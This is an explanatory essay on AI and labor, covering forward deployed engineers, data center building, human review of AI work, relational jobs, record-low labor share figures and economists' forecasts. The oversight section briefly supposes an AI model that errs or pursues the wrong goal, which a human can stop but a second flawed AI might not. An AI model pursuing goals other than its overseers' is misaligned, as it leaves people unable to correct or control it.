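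The growth started from a very small base. Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026) cites 643 postings on the job site Indeed in April 2025 and 5,330 a year later. Nazarova's *Forward deployed engineers* (2026) puts the American total for the first nine months of 2026 at just over 7,300. The two counts are hard to reconcile and must define the job differently, but by either one the occupation is tiny compared with software engineering. Companies may also advertise a position several times or never fill it, so the number of postings may exceed the number of new jobs.

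Some of the demand comes from AI companies' investment plans. *FDE arms race*, by the investor Tunguz, counts almost $10 billion that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google committed to such work within 12 months. *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (Hale, 2026) describes the effort as an attempt to prove that AI is worth the money. These engineers complement AI, because the models bring in little revenue until somebody makes them useful. But their pay could fall if AI companies ran short of money, even if AI never learned to do the job.

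AI can already do part of a forward deployed engineer's job. Palantir's *AI FDE* is an agent that operates the company's data platform in response to typed requests. It can build the pipelines that move data between systems, write functions and applications, and test its own changes, which it submits for review by default. Somebody still has to find out what the customer needs, ask for the right thing and approve the result. The agent has therefore taken over much of the building but little of the work before and after it, which forms the outside of Narayanan and Kapoor's sandwich.

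Google goes further and says AI can automate some of what these engineers do, according to The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers*. Yet The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported in May 2026 that Google was hiring for the role so urgently that it had cut its interviews from as many as six over several weeks to as few as two in two days. Both can be true if automating part of the job makes the rest more valuable, as it did for the worker at task B.

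The best reason to expect this work to last is that businesses are messy. Nobody has written down why the sales team ignores one database and trusts another, and employees may tell a visiting engineer things they wouldn't type into a chat window. But much of the work is installation, and a company that has connected its data to an AI system doesn't need to start over. The supplier can also use what it learned to serve the next customer, and better models may need less adapting to each business. Demand could therefore fall after a few busy years, as demand for new code does in "Robots Are Us", while a smaller group of engineers stays on to handle unusual customers.

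### Building and repairing data centers

AI also needs buildings, power lines, cooling systems and people to repair them. Electricians and pipefitters who build data centers complement AI as much as programmers do, since a chip is useless until somebody connects it. A better language model can't do physical work such as pulling a cable through a wall.

Physical work might stay with people longer than office work, though robots may eventually be able to do it too. Robots have welded car bodies for decades in factories where every car arrives in the same position. Repair and construction are harder to automate because each site is different and workers have to reach, feel and improvise. Benjamin Jones wrote in AI Frontiers in March 2026 that no machine has transformed stocking shelves, building a shop or changing a truck's flat tire the way the combine harvester transformed harvesting corn.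 Neither Jones nor Todd gives a date, but Jones thinks machines that excel at all physical work are still far off, and Todd expects complex physical skills to last longer than office skills, though he adds that robotics will follow.

Data centers may be easier to automate than most buildings. Their owners build many similar ones and can design them to suit robots, with standard racks and wide aisles. Builders can also assemble whole sections in factories, where robots already work well. These methods don't work for rewiring an old house, so an electrician who can do that as well as data center work is better protected than one who only knows data centers.

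Even after a capable robot exists, manufacturers will still have to produce it in large numbers, which requires factories, motors and batteries. That takes longer than copying software, which a company can put on a million computers in a day. Physical workers' pay should therefore fall gradually, giving them some warning, whereas a programmer could lose a task to a software update.

A slump in construction may be a more immediate danger to data center construction workers than robots. Building a data center takes many more people than running it. Suppose each one takes 1,000 people one year to build and 50 people to run, and companies build ten a year for ten years. By then, construction employs 10,000 people and operation 5,000. If the companies decide they have enough data centers, the 10,000 construction jobs disappear, even though nobody has automated them and AI is as widely used as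 ever.

Construction workers' pay also depends on how many other people want the work. If AI displaces office workers faster than it creates demand for buildings, some of them will retrain for construction and push wages down, as in Kording and Marinescu's model. AI that talks a beginner through a repair would make retraining easier. Todd advises students who could go into consulting against becoming plumbers, because office jobs still pay much more and plumbers' pay could take a long time to overtake them. He thinks the case for learning a trade is stronger for people who were already undecided.

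### Checking the work and being responsible for it

People often say that humans will have to oversee AI, which can mean two things. A company may need a person to check AI's work because the person catches costly mistakes, or a law may require a person to check it whether or not they catch any.

The need for people to check AI's work depends on how well AI performs compared with the available checkers. That need is large now. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Narayanan and Kapoor, reports being mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning from supervising agents. The need shrinks if AI makes fewer mistakes or if other AI systems get better at finding them. People also check badly when errors are rare, because their attention drifts. At some point, a human reviewer who approves everything adds cost and delay without improving safety.

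The need for human reviewers may last longer where the work could cause serious harm. A person can stop a model that has made a mistake or is pursuing the wrong goal, while a second AI system with the same flaw might not. Companies and governments may therefore want some people to oversee AI research even after AI does it better than people can. But employers would have to be willing to pay for this oversight and to progress more slowly than competitors who go without it.

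A legal requirement for human involvement can remain in force however much AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy, and that liability laws and industry-specific rules already do much of this. They think this is a more resilient way to control AI's effects than trying to slow the growth of its abilities. It is also the main reason they give for expecting people to remain in charge if the technical barriers fall.

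However, holding a company liable for its software does not guarantee that it will employ people to check it. If faulty software injures a customer, the customer can sue the company that sold it. The company can respond by employing engineers to check every release, or it can buy insurance and rely on AI. It will choose whichever is cheaper unless the law specifies who must do the checking. So far, the software industry has few such rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as a sector with very few regulatory barriers.

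The number of jobs a rule protects depends on how lawmakers write it. If the rule requires an hour of a qualified person's time for each release, ten times as many releases will require ten times as many hours. If it requires a company to name one responsible manager, it protects only that manager's job. A rule can also fail to protect beginners. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated part. A law that reserved final approval for senior engineers might eliminate junior jobs in this way, since AI could prepare everything the senior engineers sign.

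Laws also apply only within their jurisdictions, and legislatures can change them. A business that has to pay for human approval in one country may move the work to another or lobby for repeal. Doctors and lawyers have long kept their legal protection partly because they are numerous and well organized, and AI engineers have no comparable profession to defend.

### Customers who want a person

Some people would rather have a human teacher, nurse or musician even if a machine did the job as well. The economist Alex Imas argues that such "relational jobs", where human involvement is part of what the customer pays for, could expand massively. Todd's examples, as Qureshi summarizes them, include luxury services, caregiving, art and oversight. The argument rests on income as much as taste, because when machines make most goods very cheap, people have more money left for the things they want from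 each other.

Wong's account of human experience supports a separate claim, that people will stay better than AI at some of this work. He scored 746 American occupations on how much they involve caring for, teaching, persuading or working directly with others. Occupations that looked equally exposed to AI differed widely on this score. Nurses, elementary school teachers and managers scored high, while office clerks, secretaries and paralegals scored low. Most measures of exposure don't capture this difference because they mainly reflect how much thinking a job takes.

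Wong's opening example is the furniture company IKEA, whose chatbot was answering about 47 percent of customers' inquiries within two years of its launch in 2021. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-center workers to give design advice remotely, and that service brought in about €1.3 billion, or roughly €150,000 per retrained worker. The case shows that displaced workers can move into more personal work, but not that customers insist on a human designer. They may accept an AI designer when it can see the room and discuss it with them.

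Neither Wong nor Todd estimates how many people this demand could employ, but a rough calculation shows how much output would have to grow for it to employ everyone at today's average pay. Suppose people spend a fifth of all income on services they want a person to provide, and four fifths of that spending goes to the workers, who then receive 16 percent of total income. Benjamin Jones puts labor's current share at about two thirds. If all other jobs disappeared and everyone worked in these services, total output would have to grow a little more than fourfold for average pay to match today's. If output only doubled, average pay would fall by about half.

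Pay is a bigger problem than the number of jobs. Almost everyone could find some personal service to offer, but it would pay well only if the economy had grown a lot and customers still strongly preferred people. That preference may weaken as the price gap widens. Many people who say they prefer a human cashier still use self-checkout when the line is shorter, and children who grow up with AI tutors may not share their parents' preference for human tutors.

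Such preferences offer little protection for most AI work. Few chatbot users care whether a person wrote the code. Deployment is a partial exception, because executives about to spend millions may want to meet someone who understands their business and will take their calls. But a salesperson could fill that role while AI does the engineering.

### What the protection rests on

The table ranks the candidates from weakest to strongest protection, considering only progress in AI. The order is a judgment and would be different for the economy as a whole, where customers' preferences protect many more jobs.

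| What the protection rests on | AI work it covers | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of current AI | Specifying and reviewing software, choosing experiments, most of deployment, practical checking | AI that does the work as well for less money |
| Customers' preference | Dealing with clients during deployment | A large price difference, or customers who get used to AI |
| A physical delay | Wiring, cooling, power and repairs | Capable robots in large numbers; for construction, the end of the building boom |
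| A law | Final approval and any inspections that must involve a person | Repeal, or a rule that a few people can satisfy |

Preference for human workers ranks low because business customers mostly buy AI to save money. Physical delay is more reliable, since robots take time to build even after they are invented. Law ranks highest because no improvement in AI can remove it, but it may currently protect the fewest people. A job can also have more than one kind of protection. For example, an electrician who needs a license to work on the power supply is protected by both physical delay and the law.

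The best-paid AI jobs, including research and deployment, are nearly all in the top row. An electrician probably gains less from AI, but better software alone can't eliminate that gain.

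## Is labor's share of income falling, and what do forecasters expect?

Labor's share of American business output is at its lowest since records began in 1947, but most of the fall since 2000 came before generative AI existed. Pay can rise while labor's share falls, and real hourly pay is higher than it was in 2017. Forecasters expect AI to change growth and employment much less than the formal models allow. The published summaries of two large forecasting projects cover growth, jobs and hours, but give no figure for labor's share.

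### The record since 1947

American businesses paid workers 53.7 percent of the value of their output in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 percent in the second. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, compares these Bureau of Labor Statistics figures with 63.9 percent in early 2000. The share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

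The bureau often revises recent figures, so a change of a few tenths of a point in one quarter means little. Hiring Lab reported 54.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026 from the first estimate, which the bureau later cut to 53.7 percent. For the second quarter, the bureau published 52.9 percent in August and then lowered it to 52.8 percent in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported a record low of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. The bureau must have raised that figure before it published the 54.1 percent estimate, which was also a record low at the time.

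Labor's share probably fell again in the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labor cost per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent. Labor's share is that cost divided by the price of the output, so it fell unless prices fell at least as fast. If prices rose at their 2025 rate of 2.4 percent, the share fell to about 52.4 percent.

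Labor's share is also falling by a different measure. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This measure covers the whole economy, so the gap between 52.8 and 49.6 percent doesn't show a sudden drop.

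### What the series counts

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76 percent of American GDP. It excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households, so headlines that describe its labor share figure as labor's share of national income are slightly inaccurate. Its measure of compensation includes wages, salaries and employers' contributions to benefits.

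Self-employed people's income is hard to classify because it mixes pay for work with a return on what they own. The bureau assumes that their work earns the same hourly pay as that of employees in the same sector. If a self-employed consultant makes $150 an hour and employees in the sector average $60, the bureau counts $60 as labor income and the other $90 as capital income.

Labor's share is too broad a measure to show what is happening to the people who build AI. Nonfarm businesses produce about $24 trillion a year. If 100,000 AI researchers and engineers earned a million dollars each, their pay would be about 0.4 percent of that. Even if they lost all of it, the effect on labor's share would be no larger than the bureau's revision to the first quarter of 2026. The measure is more useful for judging whether automation in general is moving income from workers to owners.

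### Most of the fall came too early for AI

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in his November *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026) that labor's share of income stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The decline sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year. Barr attributed part of it to changes in how statisticians assign income to labor and capital, but said a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

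The timing of the fall is the best reason to doubt that AI explains it. Labor's share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to Phillips, so about 7 of the 11 points lost since 2000 were lost more than a decade before ChatGPT's release. Phillips also quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital in nonfinancial companies is unusually high and shifted upwards around the pandemic, which is also too early for AI to be the cause.

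AI could still have caused some of the latest drop, but the second quarter of 2026 is poor evidence for it. If AI were the cause, output per hour should have grown faster than hourly pay. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 1.4 percent, while hourly pay grew at 2.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The prices of what businesses produced rose unusually fast, at a rate of 7 percent. If those prices had risen at their 2025 rate and nothing else had changed, labor's share would have fallen by about 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.9.

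Most of that quarter's drop therefore came from prices rising much faster than pay. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, attributes the inflation of that spring and summer to oil. Pay may catch up later, which would make part of the drop temporary. The third quarter looks more like what AI might cause, since output per hour grew at a 3.6 percent rate. But productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.6 percent in the next.

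Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind labor's low share largely predate the AI boom. They came from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and more cautious hiring, so his explanation still attributes the low share partly to technology, though not to AI. He also doubts that the share will stop falling at 50 percent if a limited number of firms keep capturing the gains.

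Barr listed three explanations from earlier research for the fall in labor's share of income: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. GDN Online adds globalization. Nobody has settled how much each contributed. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes Barr as saying there has been "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, and reports him saying there is some evidence that AI has added jobs.

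Barr thinks the future of labor's share depends heavily on competition among AI companies. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, as internet access did, small businesses will be able to buy skills they couldn't afford before. If a handful of companies keep control of it, more income will go to their owners and labor's share will keep falling. In Jackson and Kanik's model, however, competition helps AI engineers but hurts the workers their product replaces.

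### The share can fall while pay rises

Pay still rises when labor's share falls if growth in output per hour more than offsets the decline, as has happened in the United States. In the bureau's indexes for the business sector, which includes farms, output per hour in the second quarter of 2026 was about 20 percent above its 2017 level, and real hourly pay was up 9.5 percent. Labor's share was about 6 percent lower, or roughly 3 to 4 percentage points. More recently, real hourly pay has fallen along with labor's share, slipping by 0.1 percent in nonfarm businesses in the year to mid-2026.

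Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, make the stronger claim that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. Automation moves tasks from people to capital, which cuts labor's share of output but also raises output. The second effect is larger when capital is plentiful. Each amount of capital per hour of work therefore has a labor share at which wages are highest. Automation raises wages until the share falls to that level, and lowers them if the share falls further.

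Autor and Kausik fitted a standard production formula to American data from 1954 to 2019 and to shorter series for ten European countries and Japan. They conclude that labor's share is above the level that would maximize wages in all twelve countries. In the American estimate, a 1 percent fall in labor's share, such as from 60 to 59.4 percent of output, raises output per hour by about 3.4 percent and the wage by 2.4 percent.

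By this method, the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Better technology and more capital per worker accounted for most of the rest. In the other eleven countries, labor's share rose slightly from 1995, and Autor and Kausik estimate that the rise held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

The result requires a competitive economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output. It also requires that labor's share fall because of new products, new methods or more capital. If the share falls because companies use market power to take more of the income, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall, because output doesn't grow to offset labor's smaller share. Of Barr's three explanations, only technology clearly fits the argument. Roytburg reports profit margins at a record 14.9 percent of GDP, which is a reason to worry about the other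 two.

There is also a more technical problem, which is that the estimate depends on the units for capital. In the simplest version of the formula:

Output per hour = technology × (capital per hour of work)^(1 − labor's share)

Suppose there is $250 of capital for every hour of work, and labor's share drops from 60 to 59 percent while technology stays the same. If capital is measured in dollars, output per hour rises by 5.7 percent and the wage by 3.9 percent. If it is measured in thousands of dollars, so that capital per hour is 0.25 instead of 250, output per hour falls by 1.4 percent and the wage by 3 percent. The economy is identical in both calculations, but holding "technology" constant while labor's share changes means something different in each unit.

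Autor and Kausik use a slightly more general formula, but they estimate that the American elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.92, close to the value of 1 in the simple version. Trammell's objection to Korinek and Suh's final wage applies here too. The 16 percent is therefore hard to interpret, and so is the claim that labor's share is too high. The more modest claim that pay can rise while the share falls doesn't depend on the formula.

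Even where the argument holds, it applies only to average pay. Autor and Kausik note that wages may still fall in some sectors, and that a lower labor share means more inequality because few people own much capital.

### One threshold for the share and another for the wage

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* gives conditions under which more AI lowers labor's share and conditions under which it lowers the wage. These conditions depend on σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI, and α (alpha), the share of output that goes to physical capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery. The paper sets α at 0.33.

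More AI lowers labor's share of income if σ is above 1, but it lowers the wage only if σ is above 1/α, which is about 3. When σ is between 1 and about 3, more AI raises the wage while lowering labor's share.

The thresholds differ because the wage also benefits from higher output. Let *s* be AI's portion of the income that labor and AI earn together, about 0.21 in the paper. For each 1 percent increase in AI, with hours and physical capital unchanged:

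Percentage rise in output = (1 − α) × *s*

Percentage fall in labor's share = (1 − 1/σ) × *s*

The change in the wage is the rise in output minus the fall in labor's share. The rise in output doesn't depend directly on σ, but the fall in labor's share gets larger as σ rises, that is, as AI becomes a better substitute for people. When σ reaches 1/α, the rise and the fall are equal and the wage doesn't change.

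The table shows the effect of 10 percent more AI. The middle row is the paper's own case, and the other rows use the paper's formulas with different values of σ and the same *s*.

| Elasticity between labor and AI (σ) | Output | Wage | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.4% | +1.9% | +0.5% |
| 2 | +1.4% | +0.4% | −1.0% |
| 5 | +1.4% | −0.3% | −1.6% |

Suppose output is 100 and workers are paid 53. In the middle case, 10 percent more AI raises output to 101.4 but total pay only to 53.2, so workers' share falls from 53 to about 52.5 percent.

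The condition for a falling share is probably not as well supported by evidence as the paper claims. The paper acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce and relies on estimates for capital in general. Most of those it cites lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest is about 1.3. Taken at face value, most of them imply that AI will raise labor's share.

These estimates also come from machines that could do only some of a worker's tasks. If AI learned to do everything an AI engineer does, it would be an almost perfect substitute for that engineer, and σ for that job would be far above 3. The model treats σ as fixed, but σ would rise as AI improved and took over the tasks that once complemented it. Evidence that wages are safe at today's elasticity is therefore reassuring about partial automation but not very informative about full automation.

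### What economists expect

The most detailed survey of expectations is by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. From mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public.

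Respondents estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best match the world in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can run partly autonomous research laboratories, finish coding tasks that would take a person five days and manage complex business roles. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms all software engineers, matches a competent chief executive at running companies and creates major new technologies on its own, while robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent, which leaves 39 percent for slower progress.

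The groups differed surprisingly little. AI experts put the combined probability of the moderate and rapid scenarios at 62 percent, economists at 61, the public at 59 and superforecasters at 55, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study.

Without assuming a particular scenario, the median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasts are typically 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects 3.5 percent growth, while the paper's abstract gives about 4 percent for experts by 2050. At 3.5 percent, the economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger than at 2.5 percent.

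The next table shows the median forecasts for the rapid scenario. Participation is the percentage of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent level | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 59.1% | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | Nearly 75% | 75% | 80% |

Economists attribute about half of the fall in labor force participation to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs by 2050. Much of the rest presumably comes from an aging population, though the Congressional Budget Office expects participation to be about 62 percent in 2050. Participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

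According to the Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited in November, the richest tenth already has about the same share of wealth as economists expect it to have in 2030 after extraordinary progress in AI. The recent level in the table comes from that survey, which may measure wealth differently from the forecasters' source.

Economists were also very unsure. For the rapid scenario in 2050, their 80 percent ranges run from 1 to 7 percent for growth and from 45.5 to 61 percent for participation. They favored help with retraining, which they thought would raise participation by one percentage point in 2030 if progress was rapid. That would reverse less than a third of the expected fall, and they gave the policy only a 10 percent chance of adoption.

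Neither the abstract nor the institute's summary includes a forecast of labor's share, and it can't be calculated from the other forecasts. Suppose that from 2025 to 2050 output grows by 3.5 percent a year, participation falls to 55 percent, and the number of adults and the hours per worker stay the same. If pay per worker grows by 4 percent a year, labor's share stays at about 52 percent. The share falls to 41 percent if pay grows by 3 percent a year, and to 32 percent if it grows by 2 percent. Workers earn more in all three cases, but the share of output going to the owners of capital ranges from slightly less than half to more than two thirds.

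### Jobs and hours to 2035

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has a Labor Automation Forecasting Hub for the American labor market up to 2035. In its first round, forecasters expected total employment to fall by about 3 percent by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3 percent. The forecasters expected employment to shrink by 17.2 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and to grow by 4.6 percent in the least exposed.

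The forecasters expect software developers to be among the occupations that shrink most, while Narayanan and Kapoor predict the opposite. Of these forecasts, the one about developers comes closest to covering AI work. A fall in the number of developers wouldn't by itself show that they had stopped complementing AI, since the number of accounting clerks fell by a third while their pay rose. But fewer jobs could make it harder for new workers to find one, and Metaculus's forecasters expect unemployment among young college graduates to rise from 6 to 12 percent.

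Forecasters also expect wages to grow and the working week to shrink from 38 hours to 34. The shorter week and the fall in employment would together cut the total hours Americans work by about 13 percent. Some of the change may be hidden, because forecasters think people will increasingly stay at work without doing much.

Metaculus's summary of the first round gives no forecast of labor's share either, but it does include forecasters' expectation that output per hour will rise substantially. If hourly pay rises more slowly than output per hour, labor's share will fall, regardless of how many people have jobs. Ľuboš Saloky, one of the site's professional forecasters, expects AI to benefit owners of capital "at the expense of workers" and total employment to fall by about 11 percent, once people who give up looking for work are included.

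Another, Patrick Molgaard, thinks jobs may disappear more slowly than one would expect from AI's abilities. The number of people employed to process photographs took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had made the task nearly obsolete. This is less comforting for a student, who needs roughly five years to get a degree and a first job.

### Why the models predict so much more

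The formal models allow much larger changes in both directions. Once machines can do nearly every task, labor's share is 9 percent in Korinek and Suh's example, and it tends towards zero in Restrepo's model. No published forecast resembles either outcome.

Part of the difference is that models usually calculate where the economy ends up, while forecasters estimate how far it will get by a given date. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey pointed out that earlier technologies such as electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected limits on energy, chips and construction to slow AI, and an aging population and political conflict to offset some of its benefits.

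These reasons are sensible, but they may not justify such small effects in 2050. Even in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, output rises to about 3.6 times its earlier level if machines can do unlimited amounts of 95 percent of tasks. Economists expect the economy of 2050 to be only 25 percent larger under the rapid scenario than it would otherwise be, although AI and robots would have had 20 years to spread by then. Either they expect adoption to be extraordinarily slow, or they think the scenario leaves people with much more than 5 percent of the necessary tasks. Some may also have struggled to take seriously a scenario they considered unlikely.

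Some of the economists' reasons for forecasting low growth are also bad news for workers. A few expected rapid progress to put so many people out of work that output would suffer, and others mentioned social unrest and war. Economists who forecast modest growth therefore don't always expect little to change.

Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about when it will arrive. So the experts' forecasts will not necessarily converge as AI improves. An economist who expects bottlenecks to last can accept that AI will outperform every software engineer by 2030 and still forecast economic growth of 3.5 percent.

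Current data can't settle this either, because pay also rises at first in the models with the worst outcomes for workers. In Korinek and Suh's example, labor's share is still 84 percent when the wage peaks, and collapses only afterward. A slow decline in the share is consistent with both permanent bottlenecks and bottlenecks that will soon disappear.

### Does the rapid scenario include automated AI work?

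In the rapid scenario, AI can do most of what AI companies now pay people to do. AI that outperforms all software engineers can write and review the code. If it can also create major technologies on its own, it can presumably choose and run experiments, and AI with the skill of a competent chief executive should be able to decide which product to develop. A company could still keep people for legal reasons or because customers want them, but it would seldom need their skills.

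The scenario leaves open whether AI companies use this ability to build better AI, and what happens if they do. One respondent could imagine AI that reaches this level in 2030 and then improves slowly, while another could imagine AI that speeds up its own development, as in the models where growth becomes explosive. These assumptions would lead to very different economies by 2050, so the median combines forecasts of different situations.

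The moderate scenario for 2030 is closer to partial automation of AI work, and parts of it are arriving early. At METR's estimated doubling rate, the best public models' time horizon will grow from 27 hours to 40, or five working days, in about two months. The whole scenario may not arrive by early 2027, though, because models can still fail many tasks within their time horizon and a good coding agent can't move around a house.

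### How earlier forecasts have done

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but it scored 94 percent by September.

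This record is a good reason to give the rapid scenario a higher probability than the 14 percent economists gave it. Their survey also closed in February, before Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and before METR concluded that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

It is weaker evidence against their forecasts for the economy. AI companies' revenue shows that customers are paying for the technology, but not that it has displaced many workers or raised national output by much. On those questions, cautious forecasts have done better so far. Productivity in nonfarm businesses has grown by 2.1 percent a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947, and Barr still saw little displacement in November. Forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate how soon it will affect wages, but those who correctly expected faster progress have not yet shown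 that they can predict its effect on pay.
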